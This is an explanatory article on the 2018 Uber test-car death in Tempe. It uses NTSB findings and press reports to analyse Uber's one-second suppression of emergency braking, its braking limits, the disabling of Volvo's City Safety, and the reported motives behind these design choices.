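# Withheld emergency braking in the 2018 Uber test-car death in Tempe, Arizona

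## The test car, the crash and the question it raised

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90, a sport utility vehicle that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a driver. The ADS had been in control for about 19 minutes. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked only afterwards. Herzberg died at the scene; the employee was unhurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed these events largely from the car's recordings. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle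 Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), does not give Herzberg's name, which appeared in press reports such as Fortune's (2018).

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent, then held back braking for one second. The ADS logged no fault during the trip, because the delay was part of the design. Uber told investigators that it had feared false alarms would cause unnecessary violent manoeuvres, and that it relied on the person in the driver's seat to deal with real emergencies. Why did Uber build a car that could detect an imminent collision and not brake hard? The answer bears on a general claim that designers will be tempted to switch off a system's precautions when those precautions are burdensome.

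At the crash site, northbound Mill Avenue had two through lanes and a bicycle lane, with two left-turn lanes beginning to open out. The speed limit was 45 mph, and the road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg crossed from a wide landscaped median on which a decorative brick X looked like a footpath, although four signs on the median told pedestrians to use the crosswalk. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north. In June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians in 24 hours along this stretch, though a musical event nearby had probably raised the number. Several Uber staff who rode in the test cars told the NTSB that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks.

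### What the car was built to do

An ADS does all of the driving, unlike the driver aids in an ordinary new car. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to a US Senate committee as NTSB chairman, Sumwalt (2019) defined such a system by its full control of every part of the driving task. An ADS may be limited in where and when it can drive. Uber's would engage only on routes that the company had already mapped in detail by driving them manually while the sensors recorded kerbs, signs, lane markings and buildings.

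On those routes the software continually repeated the same steps. It first detected objects using lidar, radar and cameras. The lidar unit on the roof, which measured distance by timing the reflections of laser light, covered the full circle around the car to more than 100 metres. Eight radars did the same with radio waves at up to 180 metres, and there were eleven cameras. The software then labelled each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which it used for objects it could not identify.

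The third step, path prediction, depended on the label. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the working papers behind the final report, the software gave most kinds of object a "goal". For example, it would normally predict that an object labelled "vehicle" in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It combined this goal with the object's previously detected locations to generate several possible paths. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as standing still.

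The last step was motion planning. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's speed or heading, usually gently enough to keep the ride smooth. Uber had written separate rules for situations that required a sharper response, such as a car ahead braking hard or a pedestrian appearing from behind an obstruction. Errors in the early steps carry through to the later ones. If the software mistakes a person crossing the road for a vehicle travelling along it, it will predict the wrong path, and the motion planner may find no conflict with the car's own path.

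Uber's system was also *developmental*, meaning that its engineers were still building it and expected failures. The NTSB accepts in its final report that errors are normal while any technology is under development. This technology differed in that some of the testing happened on public roads, among people who had not agreed to take part. Uber's main protection for them was the vehicle operator, the employee in the driver's seat, known to many in the industry as a safety driver. Company rules required operators to watch both the road and the ADS, to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, and to step in when a collision threatened. Any touch of the brake, wheel or accelerator immediately returned control to the operator. Operators also logged unusual events on a tablet mounted in the centre of the dashboard. By March 2018, each car had only one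 person to do all of this.

The Volvo had left the factory with two safety aids. Forward collision warning (FCW) alerts the driver to an imminent collision but does not brake. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes without waiting for the driver. Volvo sold the combination as City Safety, and the version on this car could detect pedestrians and cyclists as well as other vehicles. It would warn first, then brake if the driver did nothing.

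FCW and AEB do much less than an ADS. They do not choose a route or keep the car in its lane. They help when a human driver makes a mistake, and on most journeys they never act. In Uber's test cars, they worked whenever a person drove and shut off automatically when the ADS took over. The ADS was driving on the night of the crash, so only Uber's software or the vehicle operator could have braked the car.

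### False alarms and missed hazards

An automatic braking system can be wrong in two ways. A *false alarm*, or false positive, occurs when the system detects a hazard that does not exist. For example, the software might mistake a plastic bag drifting across a clear road for a solid object. The car then brakes violently, throwing the people inside against their seat belts, and the driver behind may run into it. A *missed hazard*, or false negative, occurs when the system fails to detect or respond to a real hazard. For example, a child might step out from between two parked cars, and the software might mistake her for part of one of them, so the car drives on without slowing.

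For a given detector, reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. The detector's evidence varies in strength and is never certain, so somebody must decide how much is enough to brake on. In an invented example, the software scores every object near the car's path from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it seems, and over some period the car meets 1,000 harmless objects and 10 real hazards. The scores of the two groups overlap because some bags look solid and some children are half hidden.

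| Car brakes when the score exceeds | Needless stops (of 1,000 harmless objects) | Missed hazards (of 10 real ones) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 1 |
| 80 | 5 | 3 |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 80 removes nine in ten of the needless stops but triples the number of missed hazards. No threshold can eliminate both kinds of error while the scores of harmless and dangerous objects overlap. At 60, the car catches nine of the ten hazards, but a developer riding in it will feel 50 needless stops and only 9 necessary ones, because harmless objects far outnumber dangerous ones.

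A better detector can reduce both errors at once because it separates the two sets of scores more widely. Better sensors or software will do this, and sometimes so will observing the same object for longer. But at 45 mph a car travels about 66 feet every second, so observing for longer leaves less distance to stop.

### Uber's programme in Tempe

Uber began in 2009 as an app that matches passengers with drivers, which remained its main source of revenue. In 2015 it founded the Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), headquartered in Pittsburgh, to develop self-driving vehicles. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, another of the investigation's working papers, cites company officials as saying that the group grew from 40 employees at its start to more than 1,000 by the time of the crash.

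Much of the road testing happened in Tempe. Uber ATG kept 40 of the modified Volvos there and employed 254 vehicle operators under 16 supervisors. The operators worked in ten teams on staggered shifts, the earliest starting at 5 a.m. and the latest ending at 3:30 the next morning. They ran the latest software in traffic and brought back data and comments for the engineers. The test cars also carried Uber passengers until November 2017, when the company stopped the rides to concentrate on development.

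The car that hit Herzberg was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop that included downtown Tempe, one of five routes Uber ATG used in the area. The company's test cars had driven this loop about 50,000 times by then. Under the company's own rules, test cars could not exceed 45 mph, use highways, or drive in heavy rain or snow, but they could drive after dark.

Public authorities added very little to those limits. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for vehicles, while the states regulate how people use vehicles on the road. NHTSA had no mandatory standard for automated driving systems, forward collision warning or automatic emergency braking. Its guidance invited developers to submit voluntary safety self-assessments, which NHTSA did not approve or reject.

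Arizona's governor set the state's rules by executive order. The first order, in August 2015, allowed companies to test and operate automated vehicles with or without anyone inside, provided that someone, in the car or elsewhere, could direct its movement if necessary. It did not require the state's transportation department to ask for applications. The second, issued on 1 March 2018, seventeen days before the crash, set different rules for cars with and without a person inside. A company testing an empty car had to send the department a written statement that the vehicle met federal safety standards or had an exemption, and that it could bring itself to a reasonably safe state if the ADS failed. The department had no process for checking whether these statements were true.

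A company testing with a person on board only had to obey existing federal and state laws and the department's regulations. Uber ATG had an operator in every car, so it filed no statement. Nobody in the state government had to examine how the ADS behaved in an emergency or what the operator was supposed to do in response. Sumwalt used Arizona as his example of a state with minimal restrictions, though it had some regulations on ADS testing, while 21 states still had none in late 2019.

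### The investigator and its two reports

Most of what people outside Uber know about the car's behaviour comes from the NTSB, an independent agency that Congress created in 1967. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant road, rail, pipeline and marine accidents. It determines a probable cause and recommends changes, but it is not a regulator and cannot compel companies or states to adopt them. It also does not assign blame or legal liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages over the accident. Companies with technical knowledge help gather the facts, as Uber and Volvo both did in this case. Uber supplied the recorded data and a playback of what the sensors had registered.

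The NTSB published two main reports on the crash. Its four-page *Preliminary Report*, published on 24 May 2018, gave no probable cause. It drew wide attention because it was the first official federal report on a crash involving an ADS, as the Eno Center for Transportation, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Three Takeaways from NTSB's Preliminary Report* (2018). The board adopted the final report on 19 November 2019, naming the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and weaknesses at Uber ATG and in Arizona's oversight as contributing factors.

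The two reports differ in some details. Investigators first wrote that the software registered the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact, and later corrected this to 1.2 seconds. In May 2018 they wrote that, according to Uber, emergency braking manoeuvres were "not enabled" while the computer drove, to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. By November 2019 they had a more exact account, in which the software held braking back for one second and could then brake in some emergencies but not in others.

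Early press coverage added to the confusion. Fortune, for example, reported that Uber disabled Volvo's AEB because of the worry about erratic behaviour, but the preliminary report gives that worry as the reason for restricting emergency braking by Uber's own software. The two decisions were separate, and Uber gave investigators different reasons for them.

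## How the software held back braking

Uber's separate rules for sudden hazards took the form of a step-by-step procedure. The NTSB describes it in the *Vehicle Automation Report* and adds some details in the final report. In March 2018 it worked like this:

1. The software predicts that an object's path will cross the car's own and plans a change of speed or heading. If a change within the limits in step 2 will avoid the collision, the ADS makes it straight away.
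2. If avoiding the collision would take a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³, the software classes the case as an *emergency situation*.
3. *Action suppression* begins. For one second the ADS holds back the braking it has planned. During that second it rechecks the hazard and looks for another path, and the operator can take over. No alert sounds.
4. If the hazard remains and the operator has not acted, the software calculates whether braking within the two limits would now prevent the collision. If so, the car brakes, as hard as the limits allow if necessary.
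5. If not, the ADS sounds an alert and begins to slow the car gradually. It does not brake hard merely to reduce the speed of impact, which engineers call mitigation braking.

The ADS could therefore brake quite firmly at any time without waiting. Uber restricted only very hard or very sudden braking.

### What the two limits allowed

Uber capped braking at 7 m/s², which takes about 16 mph off the car's speed every second. This is 0.71 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. According to the NTSB's final report, the Volvo's brakes could reach 1 g on an ideal surface, and Tempe police calculated that the car could average 0.92 g on the road where the crash happened. Uber's cap was nearly a quarter lower than that average.

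Jerk measures how quickly deceleration changes. Stamping on the brake pedal produces more jerk than squeezing it. At Uber's limit of 5 m/s³, a car travelling at a steady speed needs one second to build up to a deceleration of 5 m/s² and 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². In those 1.4 seconds it loses 11 mph, half of what it would lose by braking at 7 m/s² from the start.

The NTSB's reports describe jerk as "rate of deceleration", which most people would take to mean deceleration. Anyone who overlooks that the jerk limit is in m/s³ could conclude that the car was unable to brake harder than 5 m/s², or that Uber had set two contradictory limits on deceleration. The NTSB's documents also differ on the deceleration limit. The preliminary report defined an emergency manoeuvre as a deceleration above 6.5 m/s² and did not mention jerk, while both later documents give 7 m/s².

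The jerk limit sounds like a detail of passenger comfort, but it had a large effect on stopping distance. These are the distances a car needs to stop from 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second:

| Braking | Distance to stop |
|---|---|
| 0.92 g, applied at once | 22 metres (73 feet) |
| 7 m/s², applied at once | 29 metres (94 feet) |
| 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | 42 metres (138 feet) |

The figures come from the standard equations of motion. They ignore the fraction of a second that brakes take to respond, and Uber's planner may have used a more elaborate calculation, but they show roughly where an emergency began. Capping the deceleration at 7 m/s² adds about 6 metres to the stopping distance, and making it build up slowly adds another 13.

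At 45 mph, a stationary object blocking the lane would count as an emergency if the software first recognised it as an obstacle when it was less than about 42 metres, or just over two seconds, away. Over much of that range, the car could stop in time without braking harder than 7 m/s², but only if it reached that level faster than Uber allowed.

### One second of waiting

Action suppression depended on how hard the car would have to brake. The published procedure has no exception for hazards that the software was confident were real. An anonymous commenter made this point under *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, a post on the blog of Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars. Software can reject specific false alarms, for example by learning to recognise exhaust fumes or a drifting bag. Uber's rule instead delayed emergency braking for every obstacle,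 real or not.

At 45 mph, the car travelled 20 metres during the one-second delay. A stationary object that only just qualified as an emergency, at 42 metres, would be 22 metres away when the delay ended, which was the full distance the Volvo needed to stop with its brakes fully applied. If the object stayed where it was and there was no way round it, the delay used up the last chance to stop in time, even for a car with no limits on its braking.

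Uber gave the one-second pause two purposes, which need different lengths of time. The software needed time to check its sensors again. Another comment beneath Templeton's post suggests that 100 to 300 milliseconds would have been enough for this, during which a car at 45 mph travels 2 to 6 metres. The operator also needed time to take over, and the same commenter doubted that an inattentive person could do so within a second. Neither figure comes from a test of Uber's system, but it is reasonable to object that the pause was longer than the software needed and left too little time for an operator who had no warning.

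The car had the equipment to warn its operator, and the NTSB's final report describes several situations in which the ADS sounded an alert. If a sensor failed, an alert sounded as the ADS handed back control. If the car was about to leave the mapped area, an alert sounded in advance, and another followed if the operator did not respond. But when the software calculated that a collision was imminent, it sounded no alert until the one-second delay had passed, and then only if braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision.

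Published accounts differ on whether and when the system alerted the operator. The NTSB's preliminary report says that the system was not designed to alert the operator at all. *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, says that the alert sounded at the same time as braking was held back. The NTSB's later final report contradicts both. It states that no alert sounded when action suppression began, and that in Tempe one sounded at the end of the one-second suppression period, 0.2 seconds before impact.

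The ADS had already begun to slow for a right turn at the next junction, and the car's recorded speed fell from 43.2 to 40.5 mph during the second of action suppression. The ADS evidently held back only the new emergency braking and continued the slowing it had already planned.

### Following a hazard through the procedure

Suppose the car is travelling at 45 mph when the software detects an object in its lane 35 metres ahead, with no room to pass. Stopping within Uber's braking limits would take 42 metres, so this is an emergency situation and the ADS holds back its braking for one second. At the end of that second, the car will be 15 metres from the object.

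Uber designed the pause for false alarms. The object may turn out to be a plastic bag that blows clear of the lane, or the next few sensor readings may show that nothing solid is there. The ADS then drops its plan to brake, so the people in the car feel no sudden braking and the driver behind has no reason to swerve. The software may also find another path during the pause, perhaps through a gap left by a vehicle that was alongside.

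If the object is a person, the operator may see them and brake. Uber's limits did not apply to the operator's braking, so the car could then use its full 0.92 g and stop in 22 metres. That leaves 13 metres, which the car covers in about 0.6 seconds. An operator who was looking elsewhere would have to look up, understand what was happening and press the pedal within that time, with no sound to alert her. She would have longer if she had noticed the person before the software did.

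If the operator does nothing and the person stays where she is, the car is three-quarters of a second from hitting her when the pause ends. Braking within the limits could not prevent the collision from 35 metres away, so it cannot from 15. The ADS then sounds the alert and starts to slow the car gradually, as it did in Tempe.

A case in which the ADS waits for a second and then brakes to avoid a collision is harder to construct. Waiting leaves less room to stop, so braking within the limits can become enough only if the hazard eases or the software revises its prediction during the pause. Suppose that a van cuts in 15 metres ahead of the test car, with both travelling at 45 mph, and the van's driver brakes as hard as possible. If the van braked to a standstill, the test car would have about 37 metres in which to stop and would need 42. The software declares an emergency and waits. But the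 van's driver releases the brake after half a second and carries on at 35 mph. At the end of the pause, the test car is still nearly 12 metres behind and is catching up at only 10 mph. Braking within the limits is now enough, so the ADS brakes.

The procedure worked well for hazards that went away. But when a real hazard stayed in the car's path, the ADS had to wait through the pause and then usually had no permitted way to avoid a collision, so avoiding one depended on luck or on the operator.

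### Collisions that counted as unavoidable

The NTSB criticised the rule against braking "when a crash was unavoidable". Under this procedure, a collision counted as unavoidable if the ADS could not prevent it within Uber's limits. That included hitting the person standing 35 metres ahead, even though the Volvo could stop 13 metres short of her if its brakes were applied fully and at once.

Braking can also be worth doing when it cannot prevent a collision, since a slower impact generally does less harm. Here is the speed at which the car would reach the same person under different rules, calculated in the same way as the stopping distances:

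| What the car does | Speed on reaching the person |
|---|---|
| Brakes at once, at 0.92 g | Stops before reaching her |
| Brakes at once, within Uber's limits | 22 mph |
| Waits one second, then brakes at 0.92 g | 25 mph |
| Waits one second, then brakes within Uber's limits | 41 mph |
| Waits one second, then slows gradually (Uber's design) | Between 41 and 45 mph |

The last two rows show similar impact speeds. If the software had been allowed to brake within its limits after the one-second pause, the car would have hit only about 3 mph slower, because the jerk limit of 5 m/s³ left no time for braking force to build up. Braking within the same limits from the start, instead of after the pause, would have halved the impact speed. In this example, lifting the ban on mitigation braking would have achieved little unless Uber had also shortened the pause or raised the jerk limit.

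The NTSB accepted that briefly holding back a planned manoeuvre may be technically reasonable, since a developmental system can be expected to make mistakes. It objected more strongly to combining this pause with a ban on mitigation braking, which left the car with fewer layers of protection. Its criticism did not single out the jerk limit, though judging by the arithmetic, the limit appears to have mattered a great deal.

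In *Don't watch TV while safety driving*, another post on his blog, Templeton accepts that a car cannot safely brake at full force for every phantom obstacle, but argues that Uber's car should still have braked moderately. Moderate braking does less harm when the alarm is false, because the people inside get a milder jolt and the driver behind has longer to react. When the alarm is real, it slows the car somewhat while the software or the operator identifies the obstacle. Uber's procedure instead held back all emergency braking during the pause and then, in the worst cases, slowed the car only gradually.

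### Why Volvo's braking system was off

Volvo's factory-fitted forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were separate from Uber ATG's automated driving system (ADS). Volvo had given Uber ATG access to its systems so that they would shut off automatically when an operator started the ADS.

According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the Volvo's built-in function for detecting whether the driver was alert was turned off along with emergency braking while the computer drove. The airbags and the devices that tighten the seat belts in a crash stayed on. Uber ATG said that everything required by federal safety standards also stayed on, but those standards did not require forward collision warning (FCW) or automatic emergency braking (AEB).

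Both companies told the NTSB that Volvo's systems and the ADS were incompatible, and gave two technical reasons. One was that the radars used the same frequencies. A radar may mistake another radar's signal on the same frequency for an echo of its own, and the companies thought this was highly likely to happen.

The other reason was that Volvo had designed the brake module, which receives electronic braking commands, for a car with a single automatic braking system. The module had no rule for which command to follow if City Safety commanded a hard stop while the ADS commanded a gentle one.

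Uber used action suppression to hold back its own emergency braking because it did not trust its software to tell real hazards from false ones, but it shut off Volvo's emergency braking because the two sets of equipment would have interfered with each other. The reasons overlap slightly, because a misread radar signal could presumably look like an obstacle that is not there. But engineers can fix interference by moving one radar to another frequency, as Uber eventually did, whereas they have to improve an unreliable detector before they can trust it.

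The NTSB's preliminary report said that Volvo's functions were off but did not explain why. After the NTSB released its working papers, IEEE Spectrum correctly gave radar interference as a reason.

City Safety, the factory system that Uber had shut off, could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at up to 43 mph, slightly below the 45 mph that Uber allowed its cars to reach. It could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. But it warned the driver before it braked, and it would brake to soften an impact that it could not prevent. Uber's ADS did neither in an emergency. The NTSB concluded that the car was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions with the ADS driving than with City Safety.

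## Why Uber held braking back

In November 2017, four months before the crash, Uber's engineers emailed colleagues a fuller case against emergency braking than the concern about false alarms that the company later described to the NTSB. Business Insider reporters read the email for a 2018 investigation. The engineers wrote that emergency actions "have real-world risk" if the vehicle operator does not take over in time and other drivers are not attentive. They therefore decided to stop the software from braking or swerving hard by itself. A few weeks later, they restored some of its ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

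The danger they described is real, because braking for a false alarm can cause a crash where there was no danger before. Suppose a test car is travelling at 45 mph with another car one second behind it, and the software mistakes a shadow for a solid object and brakes as hard as it can. The driver behind takes a second and a half to react, then brakes just as hard. By the standard equations of motion, the second car hits the test car at about 30 mph.

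People who worked on the software told Business Insider that it did make mistakes of this kind. It sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for physical obstacles, and one engineer said the cars would then stop or call for remote assistance. Another employee said piles of leaves could confuse it. An Uber spokesperson denied that the cars stopped for shadows and said they stopped for branches lying in the road. The employees, all unnamed, agreed that the software was immature and had trouble recognising many kinds of object or predicting where those objects would go.

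### Crashes in the test fleet

If needless braking was dangerous, the fleet's crash history might show it. Uber ATG gave the NTSB records of 37 crashes and other incidents, not counting the crash that killed Herzberg, in which a test car was driving itself between September 2016 and March 2018. Another vehicle ran into the back of the test car in 25 of them and sideswiped it in eight. Pedestrians damaged stationary test cars in two more. A test car hit something in only two incidents. One struck a bent post that leaned into its lane from a bicycle lane, and in the other an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car.

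Rear-end collisions made up two-thirds of the total, which would support the engineers if the test cars' braking caused them, but the NTSB does not say that it did. Drivers also run into cars waiting at red lights, and a car that drives hesitantly may be rear-ended more often even if it never makes an emergency stop. The NTSB also gives no monthly counts of the incidents, which would help show whether rear-end collisions became rarer after the engineers restricted braking.

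They were rare compared with the jolts that people in the cars felt. Uber counted what it called "bad experiences", in which a car braked too hard, jerked forcefully or did something else that might startle a passenger. Anand's BuzzFeed News article *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* gives the company's figures for one week in March 2017. The cars averaged 2 miles between bad experiences on Scottsdale Road, a long straight street near Tempe, and 7 miles on a loop at Arizona State University. Uber declined to comment on the figures.

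According to CityLab (2018), which cited the New York Times, the fleet had driven two million miles by December 2017. At one bad experience every 7 miles, it would have had nearly 300,000 of them over that distance, compared with 25 rear-end collisions. The rate presumably improved as the software did, and not every bad experience involved braking. But even at a hundredth of that rate, there would have been more than a hundred bad experiences for each rear-end collision. The engineers wanted to prevent the most violent stops, which were more dangerous than a typical jolt, but most needless stops probably hurt nobody.

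### Why most alarms would be false

The figures in this example are invented, because nobody has published how many false emergencies Uber's software declared per mile. Suppose a test car meets one real emergency every 100,000 miles, and its software declares a false one every 100 miles. Real emergencies are so rare that even if the software never misses one, it will raise 1,000 false alarms for every true one. With no other information, the chance that a declared emergency is real is therefore about 0.1%.

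Now suppose that waiting one second and checking again eliminates 95% of the false alarms. That leaves 50 false alarms for every real emergency. Each remaining alarm is about twenty times more likely to be real than before, but the chance is still only about 2%. A car that braked hard for every remaining alarm would be wrong 50 times out of 51.

Being wrong that often is not necessarily a reason to withhold braking. A smoke detector that goes off 50 times for burnt toast and once for a fire may be worth having, depending on how bad each mistake is and whether somebody would notice the fire without it.

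### How likely a hazard must be before the car should brake

Decision theory evaluates choices like this by expected loss, which is the loss from each outcome multiplied by its probability. Let *F* be the loss from a false stop and *M* the loss from a missed hazard. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, and *h* the probability that the operator catches a real hazard if the car does not brake.

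Braking is a mistake only if the alarm is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Not braking is a mistake only if the hazard is real and the operator fails to act, so its expected cost is *p*(1 − *h*)*M*. Braking is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + (1 − *h*)*M*).

This assumes that braking prevents all the harm from a real hazard and that the operator cannot undo a false stop. If a missed hazard is 1,000 times as costly as a false stop, so that *F* = 1 and *M* = 1,000, the thresholds are:

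| Chance that the operator catches a real hazard (*h*) | Brake if the chance of a real hazard exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 1% |
| 0.95 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 9% |

With nobody in the driver's seat, the car should brake for almost anything. With an operator who catches 99% of hazards, it should brake only when the chance of a real hazard is above 9%, a threshold roughly ninety times higher. An alarm that lasts through the one-second wait has a 2% chance of being real, so a designer who believes that operators catch 99% of hazards will still withhold braking. That decision is correct if the belief is, but if operators catch only 90%, the designer has overrated them and the car should brake.

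The value the designer assigns to *M* matters just as much. A ratio of 1,000 may be far too low when the missed hazard is a person and most false stops cause no more than a jolt. If *M* is 100,000, the threshold with a 99% operator falls back to 0.1%.

Uber had some grounds for a high opinion of its operators. It tracked "critical" interventions, in which the operator took over to prevent a likely collision or the system handed back control. According to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*, the cars averaged 196 miles between these interventions in early March 2017, up from 50 at one point in February. Even at the better rate, a million miles of driving would include about 5,000 of them. But the company recorded its test cars hitting something only twice in a year and a half. Anyone looking at these numbers might conclude that operators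 caught nearly everything, although some of the interventions would not have prevented a crash, and each car carried two employees until late 2017.

But that would be the wrong number for the formula, because an attentive operator deals with most hazards before the software declares an emergency, which it does only a second or two before a crash. Suppose that out of 1,000 real hazards, the operator is watching the road for 990 and brakes in time. The software declares an emergency for the other ten. She has caught 99% of all hazards, but she is looking away when the software has to decide whether to brake, so *h* is close to zero.

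According to Business Insider, the engineers reasoned that the operator would already have taken over if there were a real threat. But an operator's failure to brake is evidence that the road is clear only if she is watching it. The car had a camera pointed at her, but Uber used the recordings only for occasional review afterwards.

The engineers' reasoning in the email is also flawed. They warned that emergency braking was risky if the operator did not take over in time, but withholding braking when the hazard is real is risky under the same condition. If the operator is as likely to correct a false stop as to catch a missed hazard, the factor (1 − *h*) applies to the harm from both errors and cancels out. The threshold then returns to 0.1%, however good the operator is.

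Relying on the operator is therefore a reason to withhold braking only if she is better at braking when the car fails to brake for a hazard than at cancelling a stop the car has begun. She may well be, since hard braking throws people forward before anyone can cancel it. The case for action suppression depended on that point, but it does not appear in the part of the email that Business Insider quoted.

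### What the wait costs

The threshold formula assumes that braking will still prevent the harm. A one-second wait makes this less likely. At 45 mph, the Volvo travels nearly its shortest stopping distance in that second. At lower speeds, the distance lost is larger relative to the braking distance, because halving the speed halves the distance travelled in one second but cuts the braking distance to a quarter. At 25 mph, the car covers 11 metres in a second and needs only 7 to stop.

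A car that is just far enough from an object to stop in time with immediate full braking will hit it if it waits a second first. A car travelling at 45 mph would still be going about 43 mph when it hit the object. Below about 40 mph, the car would reach the object before the second was up and hit it without having braked.

To see how this affects the choice, take the invented alarm rates again and suppose that braking after the wait prevents only half the harm from a real hazard. These are the expected costs over 100,000 miles, with a false stop costing 1 and a missed hazard 1,000:

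| What the car does | Operator catches none | Catches 50% | Catches 90% | Catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes hard at every alarm | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Waits one second, then brakes hard if the alarm persists | 550 | 300 | 100 | 55 |
| Never brakes hard | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 10 |

On these figures, braking hard at every alarm is never the best policy, so Uber was right to want a filter. Waiting and then braking hard is best until the operator catches 90% of hazards, when leaving everything to her becomes better. Uber's procedure lost stopping distance by waiting and then, in the worst emergencies, did not brake hard. It was closest to leaving everything to the operator (the bottom row), which is best only if she is very reliable.

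A better rule might also have considered the traffic behind. The engineers were worried about inattentive drivers, but a sudden stop cannot cause a rear-end collision on an empty road. The test car had rear-facing radars and cameras, so in principle it could have braked more readily when nothing was following. The NTSB's account of the procedure includes no such exception.

### The wish for a smoother ride

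A needless stop also makes the ride unpleasant, and several news outlets reported in 2018 that Uber had cared a great deal about this. The technology news site The Information was the first, on 7 May, before the NTSB had published anything. It reported that Uber believed its software had detected Herzberg but had not reacted right away, because the company had tuned it to give less weight to objects that might be harmless, such as a floating plastic bag.

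Other outlets described the sources differently. Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona*, wrote that Uber executives had spoken to The Information, while Jalopnik's *Uber Self-Driving Car 'Detected' Pedestrian Killed In Crash* attributed the claim to two unnamed people briefed on the matter. Uber said it could not comment on specifics while cooperating with the NTSB, and that it had begun a top-to-bottom safety review with Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, as an adviser. Phoenix New Times' *Uber Autonomous Car Detected Pedestrian Before Fatal Impact but Didn’t Stop* noted that Uber had not refuted the findings, though a company under investigation might well have neither confirmed nor denied them.

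The leak was partly right, since action suppression did make the cars slower to respond. But the suppression was a fixed delay, not a sensitivity setting turned down too far, and the NTSB traced the late recognition of the danger to errors in classifying Herzberg and predicting her path. In *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, Templeton thought the leaks compared poorly with the final report. A commenter on his post disagreed and thought The Information's account was entirely correct because Uber had added a delay.

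Amir Efrati of The Information suggested that comfort was the motive for the tuning, according to Vision Systems Design's *Software reportedly at fault in Uber’s fatal self-driving accident* (2018). Timothy Lee of the technology site Ars Technica similarly argued that more cautious software brakes unnecessarily more often, making the ride safer but less comfortable, according to Streetsblog California's *How Uber’s Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg*. Lee added that Uber was rushing to offer paid rides in Arizona by the end of 2018. Both were explaining why a company might make this choice, but neither produced a document showing that Uber had made it for that reason.

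Business Insider reported a possible reason, based on interviews with seven current and former employees and on internal emails and meeting notes. In November 2017, it found, a member of Uber ATG's product team sent round a document in which he or she asked engineers to consider "rider-experience metrics". The document set a limit of one bad experience per ride for a big demonstration planned for the end of 2018. Two days later, the engineers announced by email that they were turning off emergency actions.

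One software developer called the limit "an awfully high bar to meet". At the rates BuzzFeed News had published for March 2017, an 11.2-mile ride, the length of the Tempe loop, would have included anywhere from one or two bad experiences to five or six. The software had had eight months to improve since then, but engineers told Business Insider that the quick way to make an immature system drive smoothly was to stop it from responding to every object it detected, real or not.

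Reporters saw both messages, and Business Insider quoted from the second. The evidence connecting them is their timing and the opinions of unnamed employees. Some of these employees believed the group's leaders wanted to impress Dara Khosrowshahi, who had become Uber's chief executive in summer 2017, on a ride planned for about April 2018. They said the leaders feared he would cancel the programme. Others blamed poor communication, saying teams did not know what other teams had switched off.

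Business Insider's main article said the decision "may have been motivated, at least in part, to please the boss". A shorter piece by Matousek and Bort in its Indian edition, *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, dropped the "may" and said that, according to employees and documents, a desire to impress Khosrowshahi was part of the motive.

Other reporting supports some of the background. Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, reported within a week of the crash that Khosrowshahi had cancelled an April visit to Phoenix to check on the programme. Uber claimed the cancellation was unrelated to the crash. Citing the New York Times, Morris also wrote that Uber had planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December. The company was losing large sums every quarter, and cars without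 paid drivers were supposed to help reduce those losses.

But Uber was counting bad experiences by March 2017, months before Khosrowshahi arrived, so its interest in smooth rides did not begin with him. The engineers also gave safety as their reason in an internal email, where they had no obvious need to impress the public. One employee told Business Insider that restricting the car to gentler responses might *also* produce a smoother ride, which seems about right. A false stop was both a danger and a bad experience, so either concern would have led to much the same design. The two-day gap is suggestive, but it does not establish which concern came first, or whether the engineers would have accepted the risk of withholding brakes if nobody had asked for a smoother ride.

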